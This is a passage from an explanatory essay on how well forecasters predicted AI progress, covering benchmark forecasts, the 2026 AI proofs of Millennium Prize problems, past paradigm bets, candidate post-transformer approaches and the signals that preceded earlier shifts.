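| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
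| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but they too largely failed to foresee the results. The questions are also not independent, because an advance in language models would help with all of them.

Across all 38 questions, experts working within their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. One reason may be that experts tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate elsewhere. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

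Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The crude rules did well because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. On MATH, assuming no change would have done very badly. Average accuracy across many subjects is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast a field in the middle of a shift.

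The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the risk of a catastrophe by 2100. The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but so far it hasn't.

### Forecasts for 2025, before and after o3

The website AI Digest ran a survey about the coming year from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) point out in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which allows a comparison of forecasts made before and after a major result.

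The 421 respondents were mostly junior people who had found the survey through X or a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so this was an unusually bullish crowd. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | At the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
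| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
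| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This record is far better than the one from 2021. Respondents could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. The answer fell within 76.5% of the ranges for FrontierMath and 87% of those for SWE-bench Verified. The ranges for revenue did much worse, with only 57.7% containing the answer.

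o3 probably explains part of the improvement. Before the announcement, the median forecast for FrontierMath was around 30% below the eventual score. Afterwards it was around 10% too high. o1 had been public since September, along with its graphs of accuracy rising with compute, but these had not been enough to get people to the right number. Once o3 had shown what the method could do on this very test, they slightly overreacted.

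The overestimates deserve as much attention, because accounts of AI forecasting are nearly always about people who expected too little. The SWE-bench Verified result was seven points below the forecast. Epoch AI's reviewer predicted in May 2025 that scores on FrontierMath would clearly pass 50% that year, but they did not. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third out of the 421, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high and her revenue forecast was much too low. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a 2021 analysis that found weak evidence that forecasters overestimated progress in AI.

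Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected such machines later.

### The mathematics of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI solved famous open problems at an unprecedented rate. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. The previous record was four in a whole year. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and on October 6 it announced hundreds more results. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

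Navier–Stokes and Riemann are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each in 2000, and only one had been solved before. They were natural questions for forecasters, so there is a fair record of what people expected.

The largest source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 to follow the same people's forecasts over time. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered questions about science in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 20.4% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. The experts' figure for 2040 was 60%.

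These numbers are hard to interpret because they depend on when a solution officially counts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counted as solved only when the Clay institute said so, which requires at least two years after publication. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027. Mayland therefore gave 2027 a 2% chance, and remarked that spotting such a detail would be good for his Brier score. AI solved two of the problems about a year after the survey, but neither solution can qualify before the autumn of 2028, so his 2% will still earn a nearly perfect score. His forecasts for later years were well above the panel's, at 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. For the one problem solved earlier, the process took seven years.

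Other questions had different resolution terms. When 17 people had answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), their median was December 2035, but the question counted only a proof that an AI found independently and that appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In July 2025, traders in the Manifold market *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 31% chance that it would happen by 2029. In another market, *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, traders put the chance at 5% in December 2025. Because the proof came from Anthropic, anyone who bet against OpenAI wins, even if they expected the hypothesis to remain unproven for another century.

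Question wording can't explain every forecasting error. In November 2025, the Metaculus page for isinlor's *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020) listed a related forecast for the Riemann hypothesis, with a median date of December 2059 from 21 forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters were still predicting 2035 a week before the proof.

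Mathematicians were no better prepared. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought one of the October results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, calls the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself a huge surprise despite everything that had happened that year. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that someone at a dinner the evening before the announcement asked him whether an AI proof was still several years off, and that he replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

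The doubters had decent evidence only months earlier. In *How many problems solved by AI*, Metaculus asked about a list of open problems kept for the FrontierMath benchmark, and as of May 1, 2026, AI had solved at most one of them. Extending that trend would have predicted almost no solutions in the autumn. Early in the year, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models could not do any task that takes a person six months, and suggested watching for software projects of that size. This was a sensible indicator, but it gave no warning, since in May METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the best model it had measured could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability.

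That result did surprise the expert panel. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 when the survey opened on April 20. METR published its measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

A few people came close. At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, and later press reports suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, solved that problem about twenty months after he spoke. Mayland called the statement the biggest influence on his forecast and was surprised that other panellists seemed to have given it so little weight. Their caution is understandable, since Hassabis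 had inside knowledge but also an interest in promoting his company.

In February 2025, the blogger L Rudolf L published a scenario in which mathematics would change as programming had, but faster, and an AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem using a huge amount of compute. The scenario set these events in 2025 and 2026 and attributed them to reinforcement learning on written reasoning, but it did not include a probability.

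In January 2026, Cotra gave about an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at that summer's olympiad, and about a 20% chance that it would write from scratch a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish. By August, she reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several systems had perfect olympiad scores. She judged the second forecast "beaten in spirit", since AI had produced the theorems but perhaps lacked the skill to write them up. Progress on practical tasks had been slower. She had also given an 80% chance that AI would organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, but could find no clear case of it.

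### Scores without methods

Nearly all of these questions, like those in the 2016 survey of researchers, leave out how a result would be achieved. Someone who expected 50% on MATH from a bigger model would therefore have earned the same forecasting score as someone who expected it from a model that writes out its reasoning. When a change of method makes the forecasts wrong, the tournament results show only the error, and the forecasters then have to work out why.

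Steinhardt is the main exception, because in 2022 he published his reasons along with his numbers. Reviewing such reasons later can show whether a forecaster was right for the right reasons, which a percentile cannot. For MATH, he listed possible sources of improvement and guessed the size of each. They included better ways of choosing among many attempts, more mathematical training data, better written reasoning and larger models. A year later, he attributed about 11 points of the gain to a larger and better-trained model and about 8 to fine-tuning on worked solutions that had reached the right answer. He had forgotten that new models would also have more general training data.

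The contest's rules also excluded the result that best indicated where the field was going. Lightman and colleagues raised their score by roughly another ten points when they used a trained verifier to pick the best of many solutions, but this score didn't count because they had trained the verifier on data the rules did not allow. The rule made sense for a fair comparison between systems.

Better forecasters would not fix this, because someone would still have to ask them about methods. The same is true of AI systems, even though the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 they were probably about as good as the best people at general forecasting.

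Forecasting errors can still be useful if someone investigates them quickly. Results available in the summer of 2022 showed that forecasters had missed by 38 points on MATH and by about 10 or less on the other three benchmarks. Anyone who looked into why MATH was different would have found a model that wrote out its working and chose its answer by a vote among many attempts, 26 months before OpenAI released o1.

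## Shifts that were predicted and did not come, and shifts predicted now

The tournaments rarely included questions about which method would win, but governments, companies and famous researchers have often staked money or their reputations on an answer. Several of their best-known bets failed. These bets are too selective a sample to give a failure rate, but they show how mistaken predictions looked when they were made.

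People tend to remember the wildest failed predictions, and some of those are not genuine, so grants, prototypes and published results are safer evidence than quotations. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied saying it, and that the article got basic facts wrong, including Alan Turing's first name.

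### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules, such as "if the order includes this disk drive, add that cable", and applies them to new cases. The first commercial success, R1, configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, R1 was saving the company about $40 million a year by 1986. By 1988, the chemical company DuPont had 500 expert systems in development and 100 in use, which saved it about $10 million a year, or roughly $100,000 each.

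In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Its engineers designed machines whose many processors would carry out logical inferences in parallel. The government spent roughly $400 million, and the United States and Britain started large programmes of their own, partly in response.

The project produced working machines, but hardly anyone outside it wanted them. In 1992 the ministry in charge offered the software free to anyone. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that special hardware for logic had lost most of its advantage. Expert systems were also expensive to maintain, because people had to keep rewriting the rules, and they failed on cases that nobody had foreseen.

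The savings at Digital were real, but they showed that the product was useful, not that it would lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser's impression is that most of the excitement of the early 1980s was about such products. Businesses still use hand-written rules for jobs like checking tax forms. The Fifth Generation's planners were also right that AI would need massively parallel hardware, though today's AI chips multiply numbers rather than apply rules of logic.

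### Capsule networks and brain-inspired chips

After AlexNet, Hinton's next big idea was to replace convolutional networks, the kind that had made him famous. These networks usually pool neighbouring results, which discards some information about where each part of an object is. Hinton called pooling "a big mistake" and proposed capsules, groups of units that output a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a part, such as a nose, is present, and its direction describes the part's position and angle.

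Each capsule predicts what the larger object should look like. A nose capsule $i$ sends a face capsule $j$ the prediction $\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}u_i$, and the face capsule combines the predictions it receives into its own output $v_j$. The network then gives more weight to predictions that agree with the result, by updating a score for each connection:

$$b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{u}_{j|i}\cdot v_j$$

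The scores for the nose and the mouth rise together if both imply the same face, but if the mouth is above the nose, their predictions conflict and the face capsule's output remains uncertain.

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, by Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton (2017), reported that a capsule network had an error of 0.25% on the MNIST digits, against 0.39% for an ordinary convolutional network. On stretched or rotated digits, which neither network had seen in training, the capsule network got 79% right and the ordinary network 66%. On small colour photographs the capsule network's error was 10.6%, about what convolutional networks had achieved several years earlier. The paper acknowledged this and compared capsules to recurrent networks for speech recognition around 2000, which were promising but still needed many small insights.

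Those insights did not come fast enough. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google used capsules as their main example of an idea that existing chips and software ran badly, which made large experiments difficult. Hinton was right that something would challenge convolution in computer vision, but the challenger, from 2020, was the transformer, which is built on attention. Like capsules, attention gives more weight to vectors that match, but the transformer's designers did not get this idea from capsules.

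A forecaster in 2017 had good reason to take capsules seriously. Hinton had been right about neural networks when most of the field was wrong, and capsules' results on digits looked a lot like those of neural networks in 2010. But neural networks had also beaten other methods on speech and traffic signs before they reached ImageNet, and capsules never had a comparable run of successes outside small test sets.

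Brain-inspired chips received more funding. In these chips, artificial neurons send short pulses, or spikes, as real neurons do, and sit next to the memory that holds their connection strengths. DARPA started a programme in 2008, and in 2014 IBM unveiled the resulting TrueNorth chip. It had a million neurons and 256 million connections, and used about 70 milliwatts of power. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which spent about €600 million over ten years, also built such machines.

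The chips were very efficient, but nobody knew how to train spiking networks to perform as well as ordinary deep networks. LeCun made this objection within days of TrueNorth's launch. IBM later got convolutional networks to run on the chip, and its 2023 successor, NorthPole, did not use spikes. NorthPole kept the memory beside the processors, and on a standard vision network it did about 25 times as much work per unit of energy as a graphics chip made with similar technology. Keeping memory close to the processors is still useful because moving data is one of the main uses of energy in running any large model. The prediction that engineers would have to copy the brain's signals has not come true.

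### Reinforcement learning from scratch

Around 2016, many people at the leading laboratories expected general AI to come from reinforcement learning in games and simulated worlds. A program would start with no knowledge and learn every skill it needed by acting and receiving rewards. DeepMind had taught one algorithm to play several Atari games before Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and a year later AlphaGo Zero surpassed it without studying any human games. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a collection of more than 1,000 games and other computer tasks for training a general agent.

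Results in games kept improving. In April 2019, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. But it could use only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and its skill was useless for anything else. Universe had faded by then. An agent that starts from nothing has to find a reward by chance before it can learn. That can take millions of attempts, which a simulator can provide for Dota but not for a business negotiation.

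LeCun had given a better forecast in a December 2016 lecture. If intelligence were a cake, he said, learning without labels would be the cake and reinforcement learning only the cherry on top. Within OpenAI, Sutskever seems to have reached a similar view. 许 reports in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年* that Jerry Tworek, a leading developer of o1, remembers Sutskever telling a staff meeting in early 2019 that the plan was to train a huge generative model on all available data and then apply reinforcement learning. Tworek was speaking years after the plan had worked. Still, OpenAI published its first experiments in training GPT-2 on human preferences in September 2019.

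The prediction was roughly right about the role of reinforcement learning and wrong about the starting point. R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, much as AlphaGo Zero had, but it started from a pretrained model. Someone who dismissed reinforcement learning in 2020 would not have foreseen either of the next two shifts.

### State-space models and the Frankle–Rush wager

State-space models went after the transformer's most obvious weakness, the cost of comparing every token with every other. Like a recurrent network, such a model keeps a running summary $h_t$ of the text so far, but it updates the summary with multiplication and addition alone:

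$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

Because these steps are linear, a chip can compute them for a whole text in parallel during training, which it cannot do for an ordinary recurrent network. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square. In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, in which $B$, $C$ and the effect of $A$ depend on the current token, so the model can keep or discard information depending on what it reads. A Mamba model with about 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size and generated text about five times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

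But the summary has a fixed size. If a state-space model is given a phone book and then asked about one name, it can answer only if its summary still contains that entry, whereas a transformer can refer back to the full text. In 2024, researchers at Nvidia compared the designs at 8 billion weights and found that pure state-space models did worse on tasks like this. A hybrid with attention in only 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 of their standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. State-space layers did not replace the transformer, but several companies have since released hybrids that combine the two.

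This outcome complicates the wager between Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush. According to the terms reproduced on Manifold, Frankle bet that on January 1, 2027, "a Transformer-like model" will still hold "the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in language processing, and Rush bet against it. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, count as long as the experts are transformers, according to a trader who asked Rush. The terms do not define "Transformer-like" further.

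Mathematically, the boundary is blurry. Writing out the state-space formula for a whole text, with fixed $A$, $B$ and $C$, gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} C A^{t-s} B\, x_s$$

This is a weighted sum over all earlier tokens, as attention is, but the weights are computed differently. Another market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, uses a more precise criterion, requiring attention layers to do most of the mixing of information between tokens. Traders gave this a 44% chance. Nvidia's hybrid would not meet that criterion, but it could easily count as "Transformer-like".

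With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks almost certain to win. The transformer's best-known critics still describe it as the design leading labs are scaling up. The Metaculus forecast for the same proposition was 72% when 13 people had answered, and later rose to 90%.

### The candidates of 2026

The shifts predicted now have eminent backers and a lot of money, as did most of the predicted shifts that did not come. Many of their advocates think the main fault of today's models is that they stop learning. Developers train a model, fix its weights and release it, and it can then adapt only to what is in its prompt.

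Richard Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any model of it, so any model will always be approximate and must keep updating. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. In its first research post, described in The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Oak Lab objects that ordinary training attributes each error to all the weights and so learns noise along with real patterns.

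Ordinary training uses the same step size $\eta$ for every weight. Sutton's older algorithm, IDBD, gives each weight its own. A weight's step size grows when recent updates keep pushing it in the same direction, because its input is probably informative, and shrinks when the updates keep cancelling out, because the input is probably noise. Oak Lab has extended this to neural networks and says that its version finds the pattern in tests where noise causes the standard method to fail. Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns all the time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

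The full plan is much less complete. The NeurIPS abstract for *The Oak Architecture* describes an agent that would invent features of its world, set itself tasks based on them, learn to solve those tasks, model the results and plan with those models. Sutton has acknowledged that several of these steps depend on reliable continual deep learning, which does not yet exist.

Tworek helped to create the previous shift. He left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), Tworek believed in 2024 that large-scale reinforcement learning might bring artificial general intelligence by 2025. He now thinks that researchers were training models on tasks much like the tests, so scores rose faster than real-world reliability. A model can learn from its prompt,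 but the prompt has limited room. Further training changes the weights permanently, but it takes a lot of data and can erase old skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Core Automation wants to build a model with a third way to learn, and its design may still contain parts of the transformer.

Investors have put large sums into related ideas. Core Automation was seeking up to $500 million in August, according to a regulatory filing reported by Axios (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Adaption Labs, whose co-founder Sara Hooker says the current design is reaching saturation, raised $50 million for models that adapt efficiently as they work. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to reduce the amount of data that models need. The company estimates in The Decoder that current models use 100,000 to a million times as much data to learn as people do.

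LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is betting on world models, which predict how a situation will change and what an action will do to it. He argues that predicting the next word is a poor way to learn physics or to plan. His preferred design, JEPA, does not try to predict every pixel of the next moment in a video. An encoder $E$ turns each image into a list of numbers, and a predictor $P$ tries to predict the next list from the current one and the chosen action $a$. In simplified form, training reduces

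$$\lVert P(E(x_t), a) - E(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

The encoder could reduce the prediction error to zero by giving every image the same list, so training must include a way to prevent that. After training, a robot can compare the predicted results of several actions and choose the action whose result is closest to its goal. Triggs (2026) reports in *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?* that a version built at Meta completed 65 to 80% of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects. The tests took place in laboratories, and the model had already trained on video of robots.

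AMI sought €500 million, according to Fortune (2025), and raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its investors include Nvidia, which sells chips to developers of transformers too and so gains whichever approach wins. The size of a funding round may also reflect the founder's fame more than the method. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion in seed funding for his company Discovery Loop, as BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported in December.

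Other researchers want models to reason without writing words. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the internal state that produced it may be thousands of numbers. Zuzanna Stamirowska, who runs the company Pathway, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that developers have added written reasoning to a design poorly suited to it. Pathway's model reasons in its internal state and has 150 million weights, fewer than the largest transformer of 2017. In a 2024 experiment at Meta called Coconut, a language model used its internal state as its next input. This method beat written reasoning on a logic puzzle that required searching among many paths, but did worse on school mathematics. Reasoning done this way would also be harder for people to read.

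David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, has returned to the 2016 prediction. He left Google DeepMind for a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, as Fortune (2026) confirmed in January. His investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe its goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining or imitating people. An investors' announcement can't be expected to explain how such a system will find its first rewards outside a game.

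Llion Jones, a co-inventor of the transformer, doubts that scaling it will be enough, but he does not back a particular successor. His company, Sakana AI (2026), has set up a group for speculative research and warns that the first step towards a better method may look like a step backwards. That description fits neural networks in the 1990s, but backers of capsules could have said the same in 2018, and capsules did not bring the predicted shift.

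### The case that present methods suffice

Many confident claims about the limits of current methods have proved wrong. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), Melanie Mitchell named abstract reasoning as one of the field's biggest problems and said that no AI system came close to people on the ARC puzzles. About a year later, o3 did well on puzzles of that type, with a new way of training but no new kind of network. The mathematical results of 2026 are even harder to reconcile with the idea that language models had reached a dead end.

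Developers can also work around a weakness without removing it. Anil complains that a transformer has a fixed depth, because information passes through at most about a hundred layers before the model must produce a token. But a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning goes through its layers 10,000 times, which allows up to a million sequential steps. Although Anil calls this an expensive patch, it has produced most of the recent progress in reasoning, and it improves as chips get cheaper.

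Continual learning may have a similar workaround. A model can keep notes, search them and hold long documents in its prompt, while its developer collects its failures and trains a new version every few months. Tworek replies that the laboratory is then doing the learning, not the model. That is true, but a customer may not care. The difference matters most for knowledge that never reaches the developer, such as the habits of a particular office, and for skills that are hard to write down.

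Tworek's stronger claim is that high scores have not turned into reliable work. The evidence from 2025 is mixed, because scores on repairing software fell short of forecasts while the leading AI companies' revenue far exceeded them. But revenue does not measure reliability, since people also pay for tools that make mistakes. His argument will look much more convincing if, several years from now, systems trained with today's methods still need a person to check their work.

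Engineers have also spent a decade fitting chips, software and training recipes to the transformer, and a rival has to beat the tuned version. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while more computation keeps improving the old one. Jones sees the same facts as a trap, in which the strength of one approach stops people from looking for another. Whether laboratories stay with the transformer because it is good enough or because they are afraid to leave it, a forecaster would make much the same prediction for the next five years, that they will keep using it.

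Better coding agents may weaken this lock-in. Tworek says that researchers used to abandon new designs because testing them took so much programming, and that cutting an experiment from a month to a day would speed research up thirtyfold. He expects people to remain important in AI research for only about two more years. If he is right, AI built with current methods will at least be able to find better ones, so it matters less whether current methods can reach general intelligence on their own.

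### How long until the next shift?

Alexander gives a 25% chance that a new paradigm as important as the transformer will arrive within three years, and the same chance that one as important as deep learning will arrive within five. He bases this on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that things that have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more.

Suppose a method is $a$ years old and will last another $T$ years. If today is equally likely to be any point in its lifetime, the fraction already over, $a/(a+T)$, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. $T$ is greater than $t$ exactly when that fraction is less than $a/(a+t)$, so

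$$P(T > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

Setting this to 75% gives $t = a/3$. The transformer is nine years old, so it has a 75% chance of lasting at least three more years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives it a little over five. At 50%, the figures are nine and sixteen years. The formula also gives the transformer a 10% chance of lasting at least another 81 years.

The four shifts since 2012 give a different answer. After AlexNet there were three more in 14 years: transformers, assistants and reasoning models. If shifts arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and one starts with no idea of how large that rate is, then after $n$ shifts in $S$ years the chance of none in the next $t$ years is

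$$P(T > t) = \left(\frac{S}{S+t}\right)^{n}$$

With $n = 1$ and $S = 9$, this is Alexander's estimate for the transformer. With $n = 3$ and $S = 14$, the 25% point falls to 1.4 years and the 50% point to 3.6. The dates of the shifts in between don't affect the result, so it is the same whether the transformer counts from 2017 or 2020.

| Basis of the estimate | Within 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
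|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning has lasted 16 years | 6% | 16% | 24% | 38% |
| The transformer has lasted 9 years | 10% | 25% | 36% | 53% |
| Three shifts in the 14 years since AlexNet | 19% | 44% | 60% | 80% |

Most of the disagreement is about what counts as a shift. Assistants and reasoning models changed how developers train and use a network but kept its design. Counting only changes in design leaves one shift in the 14 years after AlexNet and moves the 25% point to 4.7 years. LeCun and Sutton are predicting these larger changes in design. A new training method for the transformer would be a shift by the definition used here, but it would not fulfil their predictions.

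The formulas also leave out everything specific to 2026. Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers, and help from AI, will make the next shift come sooner than Lindy's Law implies. The cost of abandoning a method with so much money behind it makes a later shift more likely. The list of shifts is also biased against recent ones, because people usually recognise a shift only some time after it has begun, so a change that started this year may not be on it yet.

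## Which signals came before the shifts

A formula that uses only dates gives the same forecast no matter how many striking results a year produces. To do better, a forecaster needs signals, and the four past shifts are the obvious place to look for them.

Each lead time in the table runs from when outsiders could see the signal to when most of the field had accepted the shift. The end points are autumn 2013 for deep learning, the end of 2020 for pretrained transformers, January 2023 for assistants and January 2025 for reasoning models. "Late" means the signal appeared only after the result that convinced people, such as AlexNet or ChatGPT. "Absent" means there was no clear public example.

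| Signal | Deep learning | Pretrained transformers | Assistants | Reasoning models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest wins or records by a small group | Present, 2 years (traffic signs) | Present, 3½ years (translation) | Absent | Present, 2½ years (Minerva) | Capsule networks on digits; the Dota 2 program |
| Performance curve that rises with compute | Absent | Present, 11 months (scaling laws) | Absent | Present, 3 years (school maths problems) | Game-playing agents trained from scratch |
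| Specialist funding | Present, 9 years (CIFAR) | Inside companies only | Inside companies only | Inside companies only | CIFAR's support for Hinton in 1987; brain-inspired chips |
| Mass funding | Late | Present, 1½ years (Microsoft) | Late | Absent | Fifth Generation; Human Brain Project |
| Surveys of researchers | Late | Absent | Late | Absent | Cognitive science, the favourite in 2012–13 |
| Peer review | Mixed (a workshop 4 years ahead, hostile reviews in 2012) | Late | Absent | Absent | Most papers that conferences accept |
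| Movement of researchers | Late | Late | Absent | Present, 1½ years (Noam Brown) | Hinton's turn to capsules |
| Leaks | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present, 14 months (Q*) | Reports of a slowdown in late 2024 |

No type of signal came before all four shifts. Contest wins and records came before three, the most of any type, and only nine of the 32 entries are clear early signals. Surveys never gave an early signal, mainly because hardly anyone asked researchers which method would win. The one early poll that did ask is easy to misread because respondents could tick both neural networks, which 39% chose, and cognitive science, which nearly half chose. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) cites the poll as if these were separate groups.

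The column for assistants has no early signals. The best evidence was the InstructGPT paper, published ten months before the shift, but a forecaster checking for the usual signals would have missed it.

### How a perfect record can mislead

Suppose researchers propose 100 new methods, and four of them lead to shifts. A certain signal came before all four. It also came before 12 of the 96 failures. (These numbers are invented.) Someone who studies only the four successes will think the signal is perfect, but 16 methods had it, so

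$$P(\text{shift} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{4}{4+12} = 25\%$$

The signal is still useful, because it raises the chance of a shift from 4% to 25%. A funder could sensibly give small grants to all 16 methods, but a forecaster who predicted a shift for each would be wrong three times out of four.

Combining signals helps if they are independent. If a second signal had the same track record, and appeared among the failures independently of the first, about $12 \times 12/96 = 1.5$ failures would have both. The chance of a shift when both signals are present would then be $4/5.5$, or 73%. This is why good results on both speech and traffic signs were more convincing than another record on digits. But many signals have a common cause. A famous founder attracts money, staff and press coverage, and a forecaster who counts these as three independent signals will be far too confident.

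Nobody has counted the failures, so how often each signal was a false alarm is unknown. The table lists three successes and two false alarms for contest wins, but those two are only the failures that people remember. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 1,918 public leaderboards for language tasks alone. Hardly any of the methods at the top of those leaderboards started a shift.

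### Why good methods looked bad

Gwern argues that people ignored neural networks for so long because compute was scarce. With a slow computer and little data, a researcher can always improve a program by building in human knowledge of the problem. A general method does worse because it has to learn everything from the data. It might win with far more compute, but nobody can afford to check, so it attracts little research and its results stay poor. By the time compute is cheap, the method has failed for so long that nobody takes forecasts about it seriously. Gwern calls this an "epistemic trap", which ends only when a single graphics card is enough to get undeniable results.

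Dotan and Milli draw a toy graph of two methods whose performance curves cross as data increases, and note that the same can happen with compute. To use invented numbers, suppose a hand-built method has an error of $10 + 20C^{-1/2}$ per cent, where $C$ is the compute available relative to today. A general method has an error of $80C^{-1/4}$ per cent, and a dud has an error of $60 + 20C^{-1/2}$ per cent.

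| Compute | Hand-built method | General method | Dud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 12% | 25% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 8% | 60% |

With today's compute, the general method is indistinguishable from the dud. With 100 times as much, it still does worse than the hand-built method but is improving much faster than either of the others. The rate of improvement is the useful signal, and few people in the 1990s had the means to measure it. Gwern, who is usually willing to trust a graph, can't remember seeing one for neural networks that should have been convincing.

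Gwern also argues that the supercomputers of the time could have run an impressive demonstration, but only for someone who already knew the right techniques. Finding those techniques took many failed attempts, and nobody would pay to run those on a supercomputer. Gwern concludes that even inventing backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference.

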